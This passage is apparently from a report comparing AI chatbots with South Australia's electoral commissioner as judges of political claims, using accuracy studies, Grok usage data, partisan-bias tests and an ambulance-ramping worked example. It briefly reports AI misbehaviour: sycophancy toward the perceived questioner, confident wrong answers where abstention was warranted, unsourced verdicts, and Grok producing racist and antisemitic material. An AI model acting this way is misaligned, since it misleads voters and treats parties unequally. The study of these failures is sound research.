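| Model | Claim only | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 42% | Not tested | 87% |
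| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model | 20% | Not tested | 41% |

A program that answered "false" every time would have scored 31%, because PolitiFact gave that rating to 1,931 of the claims. GPT-4o scored lower than that without search, although some of its misses may have been abstentions. The scoring is also harsh, since a model gets no credit for calling a mostly false claim "false", even though that answer would hardly mislead a voter. Older research merged the ratings into true and false, and GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time on that easier test.

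Search greatly improved GPT-4o's scores, but 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that rated the claim. In those cases, it probably found PolitiFact's rating instead of judging the claim itself. The Gemini models almost never cited a source, and search did not improve their scores.

The summaries made the test even easier, because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack the right information, not the ability to reason about it. Their experiment supports the first point but barely tests the second, because a model with the right summary had little reasoning to do. It does show that models can be reliable when a politician repeats a claim that fact-checkers have already judged. For a new claim in the last week of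 a campaign, the scores without search or summaries may be a better guide, though they come from models that companies have since replaced with much stronger ones.

The researchers published results for each rating only for their best- and worst-performing models. Each percentage below is the share of claims with a given PolitiFact rating to which the model gave the same rating.

| PolitiFact's rating | Llama 3.2 3B, claim only | GPT-4o with search and summaries |
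|---|---|---|
| True | 0% | 95% |
| Mostly true | 28% | 96% |
| Half true | 0% | 97% |
| Mostly false | 78% | 93% |
| False | 12% | 98% |
| Pants on fire | 6% | 64% |

Llama called most claims "mostly false" whatever their rating, so its 78% does not show skill. GPT-4o handled half-truths as well as clear falsehoods, but it usually had access to the answer. It did poorly only on "pants on fire" claims, and it seems to have rated most of the ones it missed "false", a rating that differs from "pants on fire" more in ridicule than in factual judgment. Neither column measures how well a good model recognises a half-truth unaided, which is the skill needed to judge an advertisement that is literally accurate but misleading.

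The claims from PolitiFact are also American and in English. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) compared models on claims in many languages and found that the models did worse in languages with less training material. They also did worse on factual statements than on opinions, and section 113 covers only factual statements.

### Accurate claims that models doubt

Some language models are much more likely to reject a true claim than to accept a false one. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT models to score how misleading posts were, and tested the method on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. The average score rose from 0.66 for true claims to 0.92 for false ones. But at the chosen cut-off, the method flagged 92% of false and mostly false claims and accepted only 52% of true and mostly true ones.

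The share of warnings that are wrong depends on the mix of claims. In that test, about nine claims in ten were false or mostly false, so only about 5% of the claims the method flagged were accurate. If voters instead checked 50 accurate claims and 50 false ones, the same method would flag 24 of the accurate claims and 46 of the false ones, so about a third of its warnings would be wrong.

(The comparison is slightly unfair to the method, which was judging whether posts mislead, as true claims sometimes do.)

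Older models were less accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 identified 90% of false political headlines, but was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false. A party could reasonably complain about a checker that confirmed only 15% of accurate statements, even if it treated every party the same way.

### What people ask Grok

The largest body of evidence about real use comes from X, where users can tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and get a public reply under a post. The news site Indicator reported that "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

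*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. Users asked for verification in 18% of them and for general information in 37%. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%. About three-quarters of the users in the sample had called on Grok only once, and its replies usually reached few people besides the person who asked. Most prompts were not in English, so models' weakness in other languages affects a large share of the people asking.

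In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests made between February and September 2025 to Grok and to Perplexity, a search-based chatbot that also replied on X. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while Perplexity's users leaned Democratic. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans.

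The researchers then compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Grok's ratings agreed with the humans' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's developer interface did about as well as the humans, so tests of those versions may not reflect the performance of the Grok that voters use on X.

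A later version of the study used 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time in this version, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. By that measure, asking Grok was about as good as asking another professional, at least about posts on which professionals often disagree.

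Wack and Warren's own, more recent data come from a 10% sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true". They used Anthropic's Claude to classify Grok's answers. Among the 24,439 posts for which they had an answer, Grok called 40% true, 38% false and 20% mixed, and declined to judge 2%. If Grok was roughly right, the posts people questioned were about as likely to be true as false, which is another reason not to treat a user's question as evidence against the claim.

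Grok also seems free of the GPT-based method's strong bias against true claims. Wack and Warren gave 600 of the queries to Perplexity's model, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it could not resolve. It also rated as accurate 100 of 167 posts that Grok had called "mixed", so Grok may use that verdict too often. This is weaker evidence than a check by people, because two models that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

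Grok's biggest fault in this study was its sourcing. Only 30% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% offered no evidence. ECSA would turn away a complainant who offered so little support, and users have no better reason to accept such answers from a chatbot.

### Why agreement is not the same as truth

All these figures measure how often a model agrees with fact-checkers, who make mistakes and whose verdicts can become outdated when the evidence changes. Fact-checkers also disagree with each other so often that even a model that judged every claim correctly could not score close to 100%.

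Suppose two fact-checkers rate 100 posts and agree on 60. On the other 40, a model can match at most one of them. If the fact-checkers are right whenever they agree, even a model that is always right would match them only 80% of the time on average. A score of 58% is therefore closer to the maximum than it looks, but the model could still often be wrong on posts where the fact-checkers were right.

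A model and a fact-checker can also give the same rating for different reasons. PolitiFact's "half true" covers claims that leave out important details or take things out of context. A model might choose "half true" because of a wrong number when the fact-checker chose it because of a missing date. The test would count this as a success, although the voter would get the wrong explanation. The separate tests in section 113 make it harder to confuse such reasons.

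### Claims about recent events

Campaign claims are often only hours old when voters ask about them, but most claims used to test models are years old. Reporters and officials have usually since published evidence that nobody had when the claims were made.

In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) measured how much a model's accuracy improves when it can see evidence that appeared after a claim was made. They dated each piece of evidence in a standard collection of fact-checked claims, then tested a model with and without the later material. The model was 78.2% accurate with only the earlier evidence and 84.4% accurate with all of it. They attribute about half of the 6.2-point difference to hindsight and the rest to the restricted version containing less evidence. The difference was negligible on another collection, which included little later evidence.

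Models can also memorise how events turned out. Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to judge claims with no evidence, first as written and then with the names hidden. The share of true claims that it judged true fell from 42% to 13%. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised outcomes. Memorisation probably explains part of the drop, but hiding the names also removes information anyone would need to check a claim. For example, nobody could tell whether an unnamed country had developed a vaccine, but the model still had to answer true or false.

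There is also some direct evidence from breaking news, though it is now old. *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025) describes a study by the DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation. The study found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers to people trying to verify reports during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. That same month, The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found ten leading chatbots prone to repeating falsehoods, including some about the Australian federal election in May. Models have improved a great deal since, but they still cannot retrieve evidence that does not yet exist, so in the first hours of a story it is often best for them to abstain.

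### When models abstain, and whether they are consistent

Models seem better at abstaining when they have no evidence than when their evidence is vague or contradictory. *Polistemics* (2026) asked models about parties' positions in German and Dutch elections and varied the documents they could use. OpenAI's GPT model abstained every time the documents contained no answer. But when the documents were vague or contradicted each other, models often answered confidently without mentioning the problem. Many of these answers were correct, probably because the models had learned the parties' positions in training. With contradictory documents about German parties, GPT and Qwen often gave the answer from whichever passage came first.

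That pattern is worrying for election claims, because a voter's search usually returns something, probably a party's press release, the other party's denial and a news story quoting both.

Newer models still have this problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 1,000 questions that required it to choose the correct legal holding, the point a court decided. When none of the options was correct and the model was free to abstain, it chose one anyway 60% of the time. Its average stated confidence in those wrong choices was 91%. The questions were about law rather than campaign claims, but a model judging a commissioner's case file would need much the same restraint.

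Models can also abstain when they know the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) repeated questions that models had answered with "unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they nearly always answered that the question was unanswerable. A model's explanation for abstaining is therefore poor evidence that its doubt was justified.

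Studies are also hard to compare because researchers word their instructions differently. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), one of the instructions for rating PolitiFact claims allows "no verdict" as well as the usual six ratings. That instruction could change a model's score even if the model's knowledge of politics stayed the same.

There is less evidence on whether a model gives the same verdict when different users ask about the same political claim, but different models do disagree. In the study by Renault and colleagues, Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false. South Australia's Commissioner can also make mistakes, but both parties at least get the same answer because one person decides.

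### A worked example: "ramping is worse than ever"

Labor's 2022 advertisement about ambulance ramping is a good claim for testing a careful answer, because it is short and the government publishes monthly figures. InDaily's *‘Stress, anxiety’* (2022) reported that the advertisement first ran on 28 February and showed an ambulance officer saying that "ramping is worse than ever". The Liberals complained, and InDaily's *Barbs fly as leaders make their final poll pitch* (2022) reported that the Commissioner told Labor to withdraw it on the night of 17 March, two days before the election. He also wanted a retraction.

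If a voter had asked a model about the claim the next morning, the model would first have had to decide whether it was a claim of fact. The word "ever" made it one. Using an ambulance officer as the speaker strengthened the factual impression, because viewers would expect an officer to know.

The next step is to choose a measure. SA Health's *Ambulance waiting times* defines ramping as a delay of more than 30 minutes in transferring a patient to the emergency department's care. The usual measure is the total hours ambulances spend ramped in a month. Counting the patients affected or the longest waits might make a different month the worst, so the model's answer should state that it uses hours.

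A model should also keep to the subject of the claim it is judging. *Ambulance ramping, wait times surge ahead of winter* (InDaily, 2022) reported that ambulance response times in 2021–22 were the worst on record, with 39% of the most urgent callouts missing the eight-minute target. Labor's advertisement was about ramping, though one about response times might have been much easier to defend.

The period matters too. "Is" refers to the present, so the natural figure is the one for the latest complete month. The Point gives 1,522 hours for February 2022, down 47% from 2,868 in October 2021. Ramping in February was therefore not worse than *ever*, even if it was the worst February on record. Labor could have objected that hospitals are under less pressure in summer, so a fair comparison would be with earlier Februaries, and that would be a sensible way to study the trend.

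The model then has to work out what could have been known on the relevant date. Reggie Martin, Labor's state secretary at the time, argued that no figures for ramping in 2022 were available when the advertisement first aired. He was certainly right about February's total, because the advertisement first aired on 28 February, the last day of the month. A model answering that evening should not have called the claim false based on a figure that did not exist yet. It could have replied that the known peak was in October and that it had found no figures showing a higher level since.

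Martin's defence has an obvious weakness, though. If there were no figures for 2022, Labor had none to show that ramping had become worse. By 17 March the health department's data showed a fall, but Labor was still using the advertisement.

The last step is to decide whether the error matters. February's 1,522 hours of ramping still came to about 54 hours a day, so hospitals had a serious problem even on the corrected figures. But a correction would remove the impression that the problem was at its worst and still growing. Most viewers probably got that impression from the advertisement, so the Commissioner seems to have been right to treat the error as material, though a voter who already thought 1,522 hours was a scandal might not have cared.

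On 18 March, the model could have answered that the claim was false by the official monthly figures, because ramping had fallen by 47% since October. It could have added that ramping remained a serious problem, and that the Commissioner had told Labor to withdraw the advertisement. A reader could check each part of this three-sentence answer.

The same sentence had become true by May 2022, when Labor was in government. Ambulances spent 3,412 hours ramped that month, more than at the October peak.

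| Month | Hours ramped | Was ramping "worse than ever"? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2,868 | Yes |
| February 2022 | 1,522 | No |
| April 2022 | 2,632 | No |
| May 2022 | 3,412 | Yes |
| November 2023 | 4,285 | Yes |
| July 2024 | 5,539 | Yes |
| July 2025 | 5,866 | Yes |
| July 2026 | 5,434 | No |

The November 2023 figure comes from InDaily's *SA hits new ambulance ramping record* (2023), and the July 2024 figure comes from InDaily's *‘Left to rot on the ramp’* (2024). InDaily's *Ramping figures on rise but Health Minister says better than last year* (2026) reports the July 2026 total, which was 432 hours lower than a year earlier, so the July 2025 figure is that total plus 432 hours.

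A model that judges Labor's advertisement today faces the hindsight problem that Lu and Setiawan describe. If it searches for South Australian ramping, it will find years of headlines about new records and could easily conclude that the advertisement was right all along. It should use the figures for early 2022 and then mention what happened later. The later records don't show that the Commissioner was wrong, because the advertisement did not predict anything.

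In September 2022 a member of the Liberals, by then in opposition, told the Parliament of South Australia (2022) that ramping was "the worst that it has ever been", citing 17,292 hours in Labor's first six months. In February 2023 the party said ramping had "almost doubled" since the election, in an advertisement that copied the format of Labor's, according to InDaily's *Ambo union says trust ‘trashed’ between it and Libs* (2023).

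Whether the hours "almost doubled" depends heavily on the starting point. The 17,292 hours average 2,882 a month, which is 89% more than in February 2022 but almost exactly the same as in October 2021. A model checking the Liberal claim would have to name its baseline, as it had to name the month when checking Labor's claim. It would also need the latest figures available in February 2023, not the six-month total from the previous September.

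Yearly totals can change the answer again. AMA SA, the state's branch of the Australian Medical Association, counted 48,466 hours of ramping in the first 11 months of 2025, already more than the 47,380 in all of 2024. In November 2025, "worse than ever" was therefore true of the year but not of the month, when ambulances spent 3,422 hours ramped, far below July's record.

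## Impartiality, reasons and appeal: commissioners and models compared

Labor and the Liberals have both made claims about ambulance ramping that depend on the choice of month. Adjusting for the quieter summer months would help Labor's claim that ramping was "worse than ever" but weaken the Liberals' later claim that it had "almost doubled", which looks strongest when measured from a quiet February. A judge who adjusted for the season in both cases would help Labor each time and still be impartial.

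### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Equal treatment means applying the same test to similar claims, whoever makes them. If the sides differ in what they claim, equal treatment may not produce equal outcomes, in which each side receives the same share of adverse verdicts. Verdict counts are then a poor measure of impartiality, although they are easy to collect.

Suppose two parties each make 100 checkable claims, and 10 of Party A's and 20 of Party B's are materially false. A judge who never errs will rule against A 10 times and B 20 times. To reach 15 each, the judge would have to rule against five of A's accurate claims and approve five of B's false ones. Equal counts can also hide bias, because a judge who caught all of A's false claims but only half of B's would rule against each party 10 times.

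The South Australian rulings are too few to show much about whether the commissioners are impartial. Three days before the 2018 election, Commissioner Mick Sherry ruled against Labor, the Liberals and SA Best, which looks even-handed. The 2024 rulings look less so, because three of them went against the Liberals within nine months. Either a fair or a biased judge could have produced both patterns. ECSA's breakdown of the 117 complaints in 2022 lists outcomes but not parties, so outsiders cannot count the rulings against each party.

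A balanced set of rulings can mislead voters too. Jay Weatherill, the former Labor premier, complained that trivial and serious breaches get the same publicity. According to the Susan McKinnon Foundation's interview summaries, a party that expects to lose over "a pretty big fib" will look for a small breach by its opponent so it can say both sides are equally bad. A model that found one fault with each party for the sake of balance would create the same false equivalence, even if no party had sought it.

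Equal treatment is the better standard, but it is hard to observe because no two advertisements are quite alike and a commissioner decides each one once. Sherry cannot judge the $302 energy claim again with Labor's name on it and no memory of the first ruling, but researchers can run that test on a language model, so a model's impartiality is easier to test than a commissioner's.

### Trust in electoral commissions

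ECSA hired the polling firm Kantar Public to survey voters after the 2022 election. ECSA reports that 85% agreed it had run the election impartially, up from 79% in 2018. The share who disagreed has stayed at about 4% since 2014.

The question was about the whole election, not about rulings on truth. In the same survey, 55% of electors did not know that early voting existed, so probably few had followed a dispute over a leaflet. Voters who doubted ECSA's impartiality gave reasons such as electoral boundary changes and a general distrust of politicians and the media. At most, the figures suggest that section 113 did no visible harm to the commission's standing, since the score rose at an election where complaints about misleading advertising tripled.

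Politicians and party officials know the rulings much better. Those from South Australia and the ACT all told Ng that enforcing these laws had not damaged their commission's reputation for impartiality, and Weatherill thought it had probably improved ECSA's. Most of them belong to parties that have lost rulings, so their view deserves weight. But the ACT's commissioner had upheld only one complaint when Ng asked. Also, four of the South Australians who spoke on the record, Weatherill, Mike Rann, John Rau and Chris Sumner, served in Labor governments.

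Rau saw no lasting damage to ECSA, but said that during a campaign a commissioner has to act like a "judge and jury in the matter of a few days, on inadequate evidence". Weatherill pointed out that the same official may have to rule on energy, health and economics without being an expert in any of them. After the 2022 election, ECSA asked all the parties for feedback, but only the two major ones replied. Both were generally positive, though the complaints process was among the main areas they wanted ECSA to work on.

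Sherry has warned that this work draws officials into partisan disputes, and commissioners elsewhere in Australia have been reluctant to take it on. In 1999, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, an industry body, stopped handling complaints about political advertisements in print and on posters. Rulings were likely to arrive after polling day, the main parties had not agreed on a code, and the industry feared that such disputes would discredit its regulation of ordinary advertising.

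No other body took over the job when the British authority withdrew. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, complains that the government's Representation of the People Bill still contains nothing on misinformation in non-broadcast political advertising. The withdrawal therefore protected the regulator but did nothing for voters. It is also a weak precedent for ECSA, because ECSA is backed by statute, while the British authority depends on the cooperation of the industry it regulates.

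### Changing only the speaker

Renault, Mosleh and Rand found in *@Grok Is This True?* that when X users asked Grok and Perplexity to check posts, both chatbots were more likely to rate posts inaccurate if they came from Republican-leaning accounts. Professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people showed the same pattern in earlier research.

All of these judges ruled against Republicans more often, which counts as bias by the standard of equal outcomes. Republican accounts may have posted more false claims, or users may have picked out the worst Republican posts for checking. The judges may also share a bias, and agreement between two models that use the same websites does not rule that out. Only a test that keeps the claim the same and changes the speaker can separate these explanations.

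AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) ran such a test in *From Leniency to Suspicion*. They gave models PolitiFact claims and varied only the invented profile of the person who had posted each one. For 552 politically neutral claims, the profile read "Proud Democrat" or "Proud Republican", or gave no party. They compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training shifted suspicion towards the Republican posters in Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B, but towards the Democrats in OLMo-2 32B.

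The largest of these shifts, in Tülu-3, was about two and a half percentage points on a claim that the model rates as evenly balanced. The party label therefore had a small effect, in no consistent direction. The researchers used neutral claims to separate the effect of the label from that of the content, but voters mostly argue about claims that are not neutral. They also tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but varied the poster's job instead of the party. None of the seven treated claims as less credible when the poster had a lower-status job.

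All seven did become more suspicious when the poster's profile listed two earlier false posts. That may be sensible with an anonymous account. But the Commissioner can check a party's new claim on its own evidence, so the Liberals would rightly object if he held their 2024 breaches against their next advertisement.

Larger effects appear when models rate arguments instead of facts. In an experiment described in Loi's *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), models scored short policy arguments from 0 to 1, with the same text attributed to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument based on national security 0.359 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. For an argument based on civil rights, the scores were 0.742 and 0.721, so the model was not simply favouring Republicans. Loi's preferred explanation is that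 the national security argument seemed out of character for CODEPINK, and that doubts about who had written it lowered the score for its strength. GPT-4o showed only small effects.

Loi does not conclude that models should ignore the source. When nobody can check a claim directly, it matters who is making it and what they stand to lose by making it. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its score for an argument to reform Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.75 when the text carried the name of Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending the limit. Its stated reason was that such a change of position made the argument more credible. But an unexpected name lowered the score in another run, where an argument to keep the limit carried the name of a politician whose party usually favours more public spending.

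A model can judge most campaign claims without considering who made them. For example, it should check a budget figure against the budget, whichever party printed it. If the speaker's position is the only evidence available, as with a party's account of a private meeting, the model can take it into account, but it should tell the user it has done so and treat the other side the same way.

### Measurements of political slant

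Most research on political bias in models measures their opinions, their tone or how users react, not their verdicts on facts. The largest recent study of users' reactions, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), showed 7,434 Americans answers to questions about 20 disputed policies, such as gun control and school vouchers. The questions came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Participants did not know which model had written each answer. The table gives the average approval among participants on each side of the issue, on a scale from 0 to 1.

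| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, told to take the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, told to take the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |

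Without special instructions, four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok came closest to equal approval, mainly because liberals approved of it less. Conservatives liked its answers no better than GPT's and less than Claude's. This is another reason not to treat equal approval as the whole of impartiality. Answers that gave each side a paragraph did much better, and their approval was only about 0.06 lower than that of an answer that took the reader's own side.

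Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Approval would be a bad test of a factual verdict. A correct answer about the $302 saving would have annoyed many Liberals in 2018, and a model that softened it to win their approval would have been less accurate without being more impartial.

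Other studies have the same limitation. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked nine models whether they supported or opposed each one. Most of the models tended to support posts by Ukrainian politicians and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. That is a political stance, but it is far from clear that a neutral model would support both equally. The answers also depended on how the question was worded, so the researchers asked it in seven ways and discarded cases where a model's position was inconsistent.

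*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares biographies of American politicians in Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, with those in Wikipedia. It estimates from each sentence whether its author supports conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's biography leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, while Democrats' biographies differed little on average. This shows that the two encyclopedias treat Republicans differently, but not which is fairer. A model that relies on either one for background will pick up its slant.

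A model's apparent politics can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put the same policy questions to models but introduced the questioner as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, or a researcher at a university or at a think tank on the left or right. It concludes that bias tests partly measure sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with the person it is talking to. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that a model's apparent politics can also depend on the language of the question.

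Equal treatment has to cover the people who ask as well as the politicians they ask about. If a model rates a Liberal claim as false when Labor voters ask and as debatable when Liberal voters ask, its answers may look balanced on average, but neither group gets an impartial verdict. A commissioner avoids this by making one decision for both parties.

### What the companies and the US government ask of models

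The main developers all say they aim for some form of even-handedness. In its published rules, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view and give a fair account of the significant positions on a contested question. Anthropic wants Claude to stay accurate on sensitive topics and to be seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. Google says that Gemini should offer several perspectives on subjective questions unless the user asks for one. xAI stresses truth-seeking more than balance. Erikson notes that xAI trained Grok not to avoid being "politically incorrect", and that Grok has produced racist and antisemitic material.

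OpenAI has measured how well its own models meet its standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question written from different political perspectives. The company scored the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's stance
- giving political opinions as the model's own
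- covering one side more favourably
- refusing political questions without good reason

The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking. The company reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*. The Decoder reported that strongly liberal questions still tended to produce more bias than conservative ones.

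OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed any political bias. This figure understates the rate of bias in political answers, because most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics. If one answer in 100 were political, a rate of 0.01% across all answers would mean that 1% of the political ones were biased. OpenAI also defined bias, built the test and supplied both the models and the grader. That does not make the result wrong, but it makes it less convincing, as it would if a political party assessed its own advertisements this way.

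Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, one for each side of an issue. A grading model compares the two answers for even-handedness and checks whether one side got more refusals or hedging, which comes close to testing equal treatment directly. Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests as proprietary and opaque, which seems too harsh in this case, since outside researchers reused Anthropic's scoring rules in *Clash of Languages*. They object more convincingly that the companies do not check their scores against human judgments and that they reduce politics to a contest between American liberals and conservatives.

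None of this would have helped much with the $302 advertisement. Paired requests work well for opinions because each side usually has a good case. But similar factual claims about two parties can deserve different verdicts, because one party may have a secret plan when the other does not. A model that hedged equally on both claims would pass a test of balance but get one of them wrong.

An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. In guidance issued that December, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write both principles into contracts. It also told them to get documentation about the model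 from suppliers, along with a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

The order covers government purchases, so it doesn't control how a company's public chatbot answers voters. But companies may not want to maintain separate versions for the government and the public, and Stray and colleagues report that companies have been tuning their models against tests of neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, a description many Americans would dispute. Somebody in government has to decide what counts as partisan, which raises the same worry as in *Rickert* about officials judging political truth. Erikson adds that voters in other countries also rely on American chatbots, and have no say in what the US government asks of those chatbots.

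### Hearing both sides

South Australia's Commissioner hears the advertiser and takes legal advice before ruling. In 2022 the Attorney-General's Department lent the Electoral Commission of South Australia a senior solicitor, and the Crown Solicitor's Office, which acts for the state government, kept other solicitors on call. Rann thought that being able to test a ruling in court was a sufficient answer to doubts about it, but parties nearly always comply instead.

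The right to reply takes time, and a party can use it to delay a ruling. Weatherill recalled that Labor complained about the Liberals' electricity claim perhaps two months before the 2018 election. The Liberals kept supplying more information and insisting on natural justice, the legal right to a fair hearing, and the Commissioner seemed to have no way to end this. The ruling came three days before the vote, though Weatherill remembered it as one day, and was too late to help Labor much.

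In the ACT, several interviewees told Ng they were frustrated that there was no way to appeal the commissioner's decisions, particularly on more nuanced questions. An appeal would have added little in the Leanne Castley case, where the commission could compare two sentences. It might have mattered more to Independents for Canberra, because a second judge might well have reached a different answer on whether Labor's accurate statement about earlier Liberal governments misled voters about the future.

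A language model usually receives input only from the user. Because the conversation is private, the politician whose claim the model rejects has no chance to reply and normally never learns of the verdict. Grok's replies on X are an exception, since the author of a post can at least see them and object. A mistaken ruling by the Commissioner affects one advertisement, and the advertiser knows about it, whereas a model may repeat a mistake to everyone who asks. Nobody outside the company that runs the model can tell how many people received the mistaken answer.

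Users also cannot count on getting the same answer. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), which analysed about 130,000 posts, reports that Grok gave conflicting verdicts. Two people who get opposite answers about the same advertisement have not been treated equally, even if the difference is random and favours no party.

### Safeguards that a model could copy

A model cannot write to a party and wait for an answer, so before it rejects a claim, it should find the response the advertiser has already given or work out the strongest defence, and include that in its reply. In the ramping case, it would have included the Labor state secretary's point about the missing figures for 2022. If the model has constructed the defence itself, it should say so, because the party may have a better one. If it finds no reasonable defence, as with an invented quotation, it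 should not make one up for the sake of balance.

Including the defence of a claim would probably not put many users off, given how well two-sided answers did in Stray and colleagues' study. Some people will still object. One participant who disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". That objection is weak when the question is about policy but can be a good one when it is about a fact, so the model should give its verdict as well as the defence.

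Naming sources serves part of the purpose of published reasons, since it lets the losing side see what the verdict rests on. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested fact-checking chatbots that researchers had designed to lean left or right. Each bot's accuracy depended partly on which websites it could use, and access to a fact-checker's site improved it. In a second study, participants could choose which bot to use, and their choices were consistent with earlier research in which people tended to pick fact-checkers who confirmed their existing views. If a chatbot lists its sources, someone who picks it for its politics can at least see what its verdict relies on.

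A company could also test its models in a way that commissioners cannot be tested. Before an election, it could run typical campaign claims with the party names swapped and with users who say they support each side, then publish every case in which the verdict changed. Where the evidence differs between the parties, the company would have to explain the difference, and readers could judge the explanation. Outsiders should run such tests too. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2025 that popular chatbots recommended two of the country's 15 parties far too often to voters seeking advice, Erikson reports. She proposes independent audits of chatbots' voting advice.

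A model's errors are harder to correct publicly than a newspaper's, because there is no single page where everyone saw the original. Publishing the truth elsewhere does not reliably fix the model either. After Full Fact published an article debunking some AI-generated images of Earth, it asked several chatbots about the images again. Grok and one Gemini model now answered correctly, using Full Fact's work, but two other Gemini models were still wrong.

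A company could keep a public, dated list of political claims that its models had judged wrongly, and let anyone named in an answer submit evidence against it. That would be a form of appeal, though the company would be judging its own product. An outside panel would be more credible, perhaps one like the panel led by a retired judge that Australia's 2024 federal bill proposed. Parties would no doubt use the panel for tactical complaints, so it would need ECSA's rule that a complainant must supply proof.

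## When an AI system refuses or labels a political claim

When a model refuses to write an advertisement, usually only the user who asked finds out, so a mistaken refusal deprives that person of lawful speech. A label leaves the advertisement in circulation with a warning to everyone who sees it, so a mistaken label publicly discredits a true claim. Television stations faced a similar choice long before AI companies did, because they carry claims that other people write.

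### Stations that carry other people's advertisements

Section 315 of the US Communications Act of 1934 prohibits broadcasters from censoring advertisements by legally qualified candidates. In *Farmers Union v WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that stations are therefore not liable for libel in those advertisements. A. C. Townley, a candidate for the US Senate in North Dakota, had used airtime on WDAY to accuse his opponents and the Farmers Union of conspiring to bring Soviet communism to the state, and the union sued the station. The majority reasoned that if stations were liable, they would cut anything faintly objectionable to be safe.

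The lawyers Petro and Bartlett explain in *AI in Political Advertising* that advertisements from outside groups get neither protection. A station may reject them, and it can be liable for their content if it runs them.

| Advertisement | Can the station reject it for its content? | Is the station liable for it? |
|---|---|---|
| By a US candidate | No | No |
| By a US outside group | Yes | Yes |
| By anyone, in South Australia | Yes | Possibly, if it "permits" a breach of section 113 |

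The first rule gives stations no reason to reject lawful speech, but it forces them to broadcast lies. The second gives them a strong reason to reject anything they cannot check. Suppose a station would earn $5,000 from a group's advertisement but estimates a 1% chance of paying $1 million in damages. The expected loss is $10,000, so the station does better by rejecting the advertisement, even though it is very likely safe.

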